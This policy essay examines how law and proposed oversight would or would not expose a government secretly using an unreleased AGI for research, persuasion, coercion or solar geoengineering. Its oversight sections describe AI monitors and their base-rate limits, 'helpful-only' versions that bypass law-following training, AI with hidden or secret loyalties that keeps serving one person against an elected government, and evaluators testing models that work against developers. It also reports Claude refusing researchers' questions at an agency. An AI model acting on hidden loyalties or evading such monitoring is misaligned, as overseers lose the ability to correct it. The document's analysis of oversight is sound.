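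The Act classes AI meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to register them and assess their effects on fundamental rights, but lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027.

The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and that exemption would cover most of the search for a battery. It also exempts systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the American one. A system that also has a civilian purpose stays within the Act, and a climate programme obviously has one. If someone learned enough about the programme to sue, a European government would probably struggle to defend its use of the national security exemption in court.

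The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to protect democratic processes from AI, so using AI to persuade voters covertly would conflict with it. But it does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. It binds only the states that ratify it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

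### What developers must disclose before release

Some laws apply to the company that built the AGI, and a few of them cover models it has not released. The clearest example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public might not learn about them.

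SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. On a plain reading, a federal agency is a third party, so a company that gave its unreleased AGI to the government would have to publish a report, though it could remove details to protect national security. The report might contain little about the climate, because the law focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

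New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315. State laws can require a company to report, but states generally cannot regulate the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

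The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks if training a model takes, or will take, more than 10^25 calculations, so the Commission can learn about a model before its release. But the duties depend on the company placing the model on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American company built, never sold in Europe and lent to the US government.

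The US government asks AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for testing new models' cyberattack capabilities and invited companies to give the government access to the most capable models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence. Some agencies can get up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. This early access is for cybersecurity and falls far short of owning an AGI, but it gives officials a lawful and mostly classified way to work with models the public has not seen.

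On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. The companies promise to prevent models from breaking into systems by themselves, and an auditor might well catch one that did. But none of the four layers involves telling the public what a government customer does with a model that works as intended.

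### Claude in classified systems

The US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude shows how these exemptions work in practice. Forethought, a research group, repeats reports that US forces used Claude in the raid on the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) gathers press accounts of Claude being used in Maven, an intelligence platform built by Palantir, to help assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, though Palantir's chief executive confirmed in March that the company was still using Claude.

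The public had known the outline of the relationship since Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. But people could not look up the uses in an official list, because the inventory leaves out the Defense Department. They also could not be sure which principles the model followed. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but Abiri reports that the company told *Time* it would not necessarily train its military models on the same one.

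Many of the details emerged while Anthropic and the government were fighting over the contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

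The Pentagon argues that a private contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon worries people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

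Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he accepts that the military makes operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that current AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic argues that the government labelled it a risk to punish it for saying so in public.

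The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under one law illegal and retaliatory. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this law's application depends on what the company does, not why.

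Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

Both lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither will settle what the public should know about military AI. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the two sides would have had far less to argue about in public. The company may have seen little of what its model was doing. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the versions running on national security systems, and Forethought notes that government contracts often require a company to keep no data.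 A developer with so little access would have trouble reporting misuse even if the law required it.

None of the reports connects Claude with the climate, but they make one part of the fear more credible because they describe a government using a leading commercial model for consequential work inside classified systems. They also suggest that the public may eventually learn of such use. Military targeting involves many staff and contractors, and some of them evidently talked to reporters. A small research project might not leak in the same way.

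Secret uses of AI may become more common. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with the companies that make it, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Persuasion and coercion: the law of secret operations

Older laws that do not mention AI cover persuasion and coercion more directly. Congress routinely forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda within the United States, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, treats messages that hide their official source as a breach. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule while promoting new protections for streams and wetlands. The agency had written a message that supporters posted from their own social media accounts, so their followers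 could not tell that the agency had written it. An agency that used an AGI to do the same thing, with a different message for each reader, would break the same rule.

Intelligence agencies face an even clearer ban. US law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, and it forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, with no exception for national security. Secretly persuading Americans is therefore the use of AGI that US law most plainly forbids, though it is also among the easiest to hide.

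Foreign readers have less protection. The president may approve covert persuasion or sabotage abroad after finding in writing that it supports a foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees. If the president gives no advance notice at all, he or she must inform the committees later and explain why. Members can object, and Congress can refuse funding, but they have no formal veto.

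If the military broke into the controls of foreign coal plants, it could treat the operation as a clandestine military activity and avoid the covert action procedure. It would then have 48 hours to notify the armed services committees of a sensitive cyber operation. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against other states, and customary international law, which binds states through settled practice, forbids coercing them in matters that are theirs to decide. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force, but coercing a country over its energy policy would probably be unlawful either way. International law would not require the attacker to announce the operation.

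### Who must hear about changes to the sunlight?

The American law that comes closest to covering solar geoengineering dates from 1971. It requires anyone who tries to modify the weather in the United States to report to the Secretary of Commerce, and its regulations count releasing particles to change how much sunlight gets through as weather modification. The report is normally due ten days before the work begins, and the public can read it. The Alameda team filed one. But the law exempts people who act solely as employees, agents or contractors of the federal government, so a private company would have to disclose its own programme but a federal programme could go unreported.

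Several states have gone further and banned the activity. Tennessee's 2024 ban covers releasing substances "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and Florida made violations a felony. These laws bind companies and private researchers, but the US Constitution generally prevents states from controlling federal operations. The bans therefore offer little protection against the federal government, which many of their supporters fear.

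Federal agencies must also study the environmental effects of major projects under the National Environmental Policy Act, and normally have to publish the study. But the Supreme Court held in 1981 that the public had no right to a study that would reveal classified plans. In that case, the Navy had built storage in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons but would not say whether it planned to keep any there. The Navy might still have to prepare a study for its own use, but judges could not check whether it had.

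European countries have a stronger version of this duty. Most are parties to the Aarhus Convention of 1998, a binding treaty that the United States has not joined. It gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court, and it clearly covers information about particles in the air. An authority may refuse to release information that would harm international relations, national defence or public security, but it must interpret these grounds narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Governments may also waive public participation for projects that serve national defence.

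The most general rule between countries comes from customary international law, which requires a state to take care not to let activities under its control cause significant harm to others. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that this includes assessing a project's effects when it may seriously affect a shared resource across a border, and later cases added a duty to notify and consult the countries at risk. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the court applied the duty of care to the climate system. A government planning to cool the planet could cite that opinion to help justify some action, since leaving the warming alone also harms other countries, but the opinion would not excuse it from consulting the countries at risk.

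The Vienna Convention of 1985 requires almost every country, including the United States, to take appropriate measures against activities likely to damage the ozone layer. Sulphur particles may damage it, but the convention leaves each government much freedom to decide which measures are appropriate.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification, whose parties include the United States and China, prohibits only military or other hostile use of such techniques to damage another party. It expressly does not restrict peaceful uses, so a government that sincerely wanted to help the climate would probably be outside the ban, even if the particles it released caused a drought abroad. The convention forbids deliberately causing a severe drought to harm another party, but not threatening to do so. It grew partly out of a secret programme in which American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast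 Asia from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. Journalists exposed the programme, and senators later obtained an official account.

Other decisions mention geoengineering directly but do not bind any country. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to carry out geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until the science was adequate and they had properly considered the risks, with an exception for small, controlled experiments. This request is not binding, though people often call it a moratorium, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, agreed a binding amendment on marine geoengineering, but too few have accepted it for it to enter into force. The amendment would not cover sulphur from aircraft, because it concerns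 material placed in the sea and so far lists only ocean fertilisation.

### The four uses side by side

The main disclosure rules apply to the four uses as follows.

| Use | Rule | Who must be told | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | US inventory of AI uses | The public, yearly | Most research; defence and intelligence; non-public security uses |
| Discovery | California's SB 53 | A state office, about internal risks; the public, on deployment | Redactions for national security; lawful federal activity |
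| Persuasion at home (US) | Bans on covert propaganda and on covert action aimed at Americans | Readers, who must be able to see the source | None for national security |
| Persuasion in Europe | EU AI Act's labelling rule | Readers | Text with human review and editorial responsibility; purely national security use |
| Persuasion or sabotage abroad | US covert action law | Intelligence committees of Congress | Notice to eight leaders, or later notice |
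| Coercion by the military | US rules on cyber operations | Armed services committees, within 48 hours | The public hears nothing |
| Solar geoengineering | US weather modification law | A federal department and the public, beforehand | Federal employees, agents and contractors |
| Solar geoengineering | US environmental assessment | The public | Classified plans |
| Solar geoengineering | Aarhus Convention | The public in countries that have joined | Defence, security and international relations, read narrowly |
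| Solar geoengineering | Customary law on harm across borders | Countries at risk | None for secrecy, but few courts can enforce it |

A lawful programme would seldom be secret from everyone. The Pentagon must normally notify the defence committees of Congress and wait 30 days before starting even its most closely held projects, called special access programmes. For the most sensitive ones, the committees' leaders may receive details that other members do not. Some elected politicians can therefore object in private, but voters are not informed.

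### Where the duties run out

Research can turn into deployment without triggering any new notice. A team may ask an AGI to study particles, then to design aircraft, and then to plan the flights. The AI inventory covers tools that an agency builds for its own use, so the programme should be listed at some point, but its own managers decide when it has reached that point.

Responsibility can also disappear when a developer transfers a model to a government. The developer's duties cover its own safety assessments and releases, and its contract may prevent it from seeing how the government uses the model. The government's use falls under its own disclosure rules, which have exemptions for classified work.

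People abroad have a formal right to hear about serious risks from another country's project, but it is difficult to enforce. The United States withdrew from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it. A country that lost its rains could sue either of them there only if a particular treaty allowed it or the defendant agreed.

The national security exemptions leave the largest gap, because the government can usually decide for itself whether they apply. An American agency can avoid the AI inventory, the high-impact rules, freedom of information requests and the published environmental study with a single classification decision. A judge can review that decision if someone sues for the records, but judges usually defer to the executive on national security, and someone must first suspect that the records exist. The EU's stricter wording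 has a similar weakness, because a regulator cannot check whether a system's purpose is exclusively military if it doesn't know the system exists.

The American government already treats climate policy as a matter of national security. In 2021 its intelligence agencies published an assessment of the risks that climate change poses to US security up to 2040. One of those risks was that a country might start large-scale solar geoengineering alone and cause disputes with others. An official who wanted to classify an American cooling programme could cite that assessment to justify it.

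## What oversight has been proposed, and what would it catch?

Officials who classify a climate programme can avoid almost everyone who might object to it. Most oversight proposals are therefore meant to give somebody independent enough inside access to notice such a programme and enough power to stop or report it. The proposals mostly address coups or AI escaping human control, and few mention the climate. The government in the opening example is still a useful test, because it holds an unreleased AGI and could use it for discovery, persuasion, coercion or solar geoengineering.

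### Officials who might refuse

Governments rely on staff who can refuse an order. Forethought cites South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If AI systems take over such jobs, there may be nobody left to refuse, or even to work slowly on purpose. Forethought also expects AI to remove the friction of a large bureaucracy, which has always limited how far leaders can impose their will.

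The same change would leave fewer people who could reveal a secret. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance per year of refusing to take part or telling someone outside. With 500 insiders, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 99%. With ten insiders and an AGI doing the rest of the work, it is 10%. The 1% is invented, but whatever the real figure, a smaller staff makes exposure less likely. A thousand copies of one AI model would not make up for the missing people, because the copies would probably all refuse or all obey.

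Discovery and persuasion would need the fewest people. Solar geoengineering would still need mechanics, sulphur suppliers and ground crews, at least until robots could do that work.

Forethought also considers the other checks weak, since legislatures often lack both access to classified work and the capacity to follow it. Many of its proposals would strengthen Congress and the courts. It thinks this is politically feasible because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and lawmakers can add new rules to them fairly easily.

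### Logs and alarms

Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an independent body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves secret surveillance. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office to have more capacity to audit AI in national security work. It argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check.

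A committee could not read everything, but it might detect a covert persuasion campaign by checking a sample of flagged tasks. Suppose agencies give AI systems 10 million tasks a day, and 100 of these belong to such a campaign. A monitor that catches 90% of the covert tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff who checked 200 alarms a day at random would still have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one real alarm on the first day. They might not recognise it, though, because a single message in favour of a carbon tax looks harmless.

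What the monitor flags depends on its instructions. Covert persuasion of voters is illegal, so it would be an obvious thing to include. A search for a better battery would pass, as it should. Solar geoengineering is a harder case, because the president might have approved it and the government's lawyers might have found it lawful. The monitor would not flag it unless Congress had already decided that the committee must hear about any plan to change the climate.

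None of this works if the logs leave out classified systems. Forethought admits that classified work, which may be the most important kind to watch, will be especially hard for outside groups to monitor. It still wants watchdogs to track government purchases, emergency declarations and decisions to reclassify information. If a climate office's budget suddenly became secret, a watchdog would know to start by questioning that office, although it could not find out about the sulphur.

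### An AI that obeys the law

If officials are no longer there to refuse illegal orders, developers could train the AI to refuse them. Under a proposal called law-following AI, government systems would learn to obey the law and not just their instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an earlier Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), recommends writing this rule into model specs (the documents that describe how a model should behave) and government contracts. An agency could not then change the terms without the company's agreement.

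The rule would stop less than it seems to. An AGI that obeyed American law should refuse to persuade American voters in secret. But American law lets a president authorise sabotage abroad, so whether the AGI would help shut down foreign coal plants depends on whether "the law" includes international law. Forethought lists the choice of laws as an open question. The AGI would help with battery research, which is legal, and with solar geoengineering, which an American government could probably find a lawful way to begin.

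The officials might try to get around the training by asking for a helpful-only version, which would comply with any request. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies log every use of such versions, require several people to approve access to them, or avoid making them at all.

A system may also appear to obey the law while serving someone else, which Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty. They think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create one, because they could have each generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next without any other person knowing. In the climate example, voters might elect a government that ordered the programme to end, and the AGI might continue it for the person it secretly served.

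That person need not be greedy. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power-seekers start by wanting only a moderate amount of power, and that some may believe a global catastrophe will follow unless they take power. An official who sincerely wants to stop climate change fits this description well.

Audits can find some hidden loyalties. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need to see how developers trained a system, ideally including the code and the records of who changed it. But these audits look for goals that the AGI is hiding from its operators. If officials told it to cool the planet and it did so, the auditors would find no hidden goal, because the AGI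 would be following its instructions.

### One project or several?

The government in the example might have obtained its AGI by bringing American development into a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make such a project safer. She announces four priorities but lists three, which are to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, to keep the option of stopping, and to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI arrives. Her seven safety features are:

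1. Fast reporting. Technical staff report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff who disagree with a decision can stay anonymous and send a representative to argue their case.
2. Pauses. Anyone on the technical staff can halt a training run, but more senior people must approve each extension. The president can also order a halt.
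3. A board. Technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, vote before the project trains a large model, puts it to work internally or gives it wider access.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks that the project is following its own rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division. Analysts outside the development teams track rival countries and plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.
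6. A verification project. Researchers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.
7. A plan for automated research. The board limits how much of the project's own research AI may take over and how far it may speed that research up.

Before each of the board's main votes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Nuclear reactor designers similarly show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following her rules would probably mean stopping, perhaps for a long time. She thinks the project should accept that.

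The board would almost certainly hear about a programme to cool the planet, because officials would need its approval to connect the AGI to aircraft or weather satellites. It could refuse if the AGI might misbehave. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves the strategic use of AI to other officials, and her paper does not cover the concentration of power. The board's role would not include rejecting a well-controlled programme because the farmers living under the particles had never agreed to it, and it would have even less say over persuasion.

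Other parts of her design would bring in more people. An inspector general, the official who investigates a government department from within, can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read the reports within 60 days, with any parts that could threaten national security removed. If the programme came under that office, Congress might learn of it within months, though it might be redacted from the public version.

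A single project would give inspectors one place to watch, and it could set one threshold for stopping without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Davidson and colleagues agree that it could ease the race, allow more spending on safety and protect models better from theft, but they think it would also be easier to misuse. The project's experts would know far more about hidden loyalties than any outside auditor, so outsiders would struggle to check their work. A few officials could keep the best systems to themselves. Every government department would also depend on one supplier, so one flaw or hidden loyalty would affect them all.

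The dangers of a single project seem to outweigh its advantages if the concern is a secret climate programme. A single project would be easier to oversee, but the government could weaken that oversight, and it would already control an AGI, which is the hardest part of the scenario to achieve today. Several companies would be harder to inspect, since an agency could make a quiet deal with any of them, but their systems could check each other and no single official would control them all. If a government centralises development anyway, Davidson and colleagues want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

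### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, usually shortly before release. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed letting these evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access an employee has, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

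In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The two best-described arrangements differ mainly in what the evaluators may see and share.

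| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish what it learns only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
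| What the company may ask to remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The arrangement is weaker than that, because bank inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

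Evaluators are also looking for a different problem, models that work against their developers. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged this, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The answers would help Forethought, whose plan for auditing AI relies partly on models thinking out loud, but an AGI that did exactly what a government customer asked would pass all four checks.

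An embedded evaluator might still hear that a team was preparing an unusual version of a model for an agency, which a visiting tester probably wouldn't learn. At Anthropic, the details could count as customer data, so METR might be able to tell the public only that something had been removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Once the agency was running the model on its own classified computers, METR and Anthropic might both be unable to see what it was doing.

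The science of evaluation is also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explained that results get less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to many systems working together. Results for a climate programme run by thousands of AI agents would be among the least reliable.

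The arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, would add legal force. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Department of Energy would run classified tests of advanced AI, help Congress judge the risks of superintelligence, and propose options for government oversight. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Such a law would make it harder for a company to hide an unreleased AGI from the government, but would help little if the government were hiding it. The Department of Energy also uses AI for its own research, so it could be inspecting companies that it also buys from.

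### Keeping secrets from thieves but not from the public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that the first company to build AGI would, by default, keep it secret while using it to speed up its own research. A small group would then decide alone whether the system was safe and what to do with it. He thinks this is unsafe because so few people could notice that they were losing control of the system, and unethical because it would give the group enormous power that nobody else had agreed to or even knew about.

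A government with a secret AGI would run both risks. Its climate programme would add a third, because people outside would live with its effects.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their internal systems can do, who is using them and for what, but they accept that full publication could endanger national security, assist misuse or give away trade secrets. They recommend redacted versions for the public and fuller ones for a group that includes employees, officials, independent auditors, and legislators from all major parties. Including all parties is useful because opposition legislators have a reason to ask questions that the president's own staff may not.

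In the climate example, the public version could disclose only that the system exists, what it is for, and which body approved it. For battery research, the risk of alerting a hostile state could outweigh the benefit of telling the public, provided a legislature had approved the work. That risk is a weaker excuse for hiding solar geoengineering, because other countries would probably discover the aircraft anyway.

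Measures that protect a model from theft can make it harder to protect the public from the model's owners. Security experts reduce the risk of theft by letting fewer people near the system and restricting what they may repeat, but the people they exclude are also potential witnesses to misuse. Some measures serve both purposes, such as requiring two people to approve any sensitive change. Davidson and colleagues also want security that would stop even a company's most senior executives. It is harder to write rules about who may talk to whom that serve both purposes.

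OpenAI had a dispute of this kind in October. It dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would be a problem for any evaluator who depends on them.

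Legal protection could make speaking up less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law protecting government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and that such a danger may be hard to prove when it involves AI. One proposal she discusses would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought wants staff in national security agencies to be free to take their concerns to Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI company employees who report dangers from AI.

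How much these protections would help depends on what a person knows. A scientist who knew about secret sulphur flights could plausibly report a danger to public health, and an official who knew about secret messages to voters could report a broken law. Someone who knew only about a new battery would have little to report. A company employee might know that an agency had bought a model but not what the agency used it for.

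Forethought also suggests that AI researchers could organise before there is anything to report, by publicly pledging as individuals not to work on certain uses of AI. Researchers have some power because companies compete hard to hire them. Forethought cites the Federation of American Scientists as a precedent. Manhattan Project veterans founded the federation in 1945, and it supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

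### Agreements between governments

Several governments could build or control an AGI together, so that none of them could use it alone. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain set up a joint committee, with a Canadian member, to manage their work on the atomic bomb. The two countries also promised that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain gave that consent in July 1945.

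The agreement therefore required prior approval for an act of worldwide importance, and the approval came. But it did nothing to inform the public, and the US Congress learned of the agreement only after the war. A joint AGI project could likewise prevent a government from cooling the planet alone and still leave everyone outside the partnership uninformed.

Getting rival countries to join an oversight agreement is much harder. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. It planned to keep its own bombs until inspections were in place, and it wanted no country to be able to veto punishments for violations. The Soviet Union rejected both conditions. Countries negotiating an AGI treaty would have the same disputes over who must give up an advantage first and who can block enforcement.

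It would also be harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a computer leaves no physical trace to distinguish a forbidden calculation from a permitted one. She suggests using remote sensing to find undeclared data centres and energy use to detect unauthorised training. Governments could also require controls inside AI chips, such as requiring a licence to run or preventing chips from joining large clusters. Programmable controls could enforce a wider range of rules. One report estimates that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, but chips already in use would lack these controls.

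Rival states have worked together on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions while they were still competing to build weapons. Today an international network of more than 330 stations monitors for nuclear tests.

In the climate example, these methods would work best while the government was training its AGI, before the programme began, because a large undeclared data centre would be suspicious. Later, a declared data centre that was designing particles or writing messages to voters might use electricity in much the same way as one serving ordinary customers. Inspectors could find out that a government was able to run an AGI without learning that it was using the AGI to change the climate.

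Governments could instead regulate the act itself and require international approval before anyone deliberately changes the world's climate. But it would be hard to decide who may refuse. If every country had a veto, many good plans would be blocked. Oil exporters, for example, could stop cheap clean fuel as well as reckless attempts to cool the planet. A majority can also make a bad decision, and being outvoted would not reassure a country that expects to lose its rains.

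Hastings-Woodhouse has two ideas for her own project that could make vetoes less harmful. One is to require a simple majority for reversible decisions and a larger majority for those that may be irreversible. The other is her rule on pauses, which lets a junior employee stop work at once but requires support from above to keep it stopped. A similar rule among governments might let a country that feared harm from solar geoengineering delay the first flights for a few months, but require other countries to agree before it could block them for longer. The delay would do little harm, because such a programme has to grow slowly. Battery research would need no such rule, and coercion should not qualify for approval, because the target would never consent.

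### Banning superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a simpler remedy, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until the department had staff and rules, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Individuals who violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

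Whether the ban would cover the AGI in the example depends on a small difference in wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the proposal, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The press release for the introduced bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a ban on systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Stan describes the bill's text in much the same way, so an AGI that only matched skilled people might not be banned. It would still need federal approval before deployment, as Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains.

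The sponsors apply the ban to any "person or entity", but it is unclear from their summaries whether this includes federal agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not mean the government, though "entity" could be broader. The bill would also forbid acquiring superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), and let the new department order dangerous systems offline. If agencies were exempt, the government could still do what the bill bans for everyone else. Even if they were covered, the department would be part of the president's cabinet and would need the president's other officials to comply.

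Critics object that a ban would be unenforceable and would cost too much. Enforcement is a serious problem for the pause, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and soon afterwards a developer could train it without exceeding the limit. The department could lower the limit, but it would then have to watch many more companies.

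A law in one country also cannot stop another. Common Dreams, a progressive news site sympathetic to the ban, reports the argument that China would build superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies that China is worried about the same danger and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. The statistician Will Fithian wants the United States to immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China. The bill would make international agreements official US policy, but such agreements need ways to verify compliance, and most of these are not ready.

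Supporters of superintelligence include climate change among the problems it could solve, so delaying it might harm people. For the climate alone, the harm is probably smaller than it sounds, because much of the delay in climate policy comes from construction and politics, and specialised tools that search for new battery materials need far less computation than the bill's limit. The pause would do more to slow general research, where the largest models are most useful.

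The bill was still in committee in early November. Sanders has since urged what he called the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto it. If the bill became law, it would be most useful against a government that did not yet have a superintelligent system, because American companies could no longer lawfully build one to sell or surrender to that government. If a government already had one in secret, its own officials would be enforcing the law it was breaking, so someone inside would still have to come forward.
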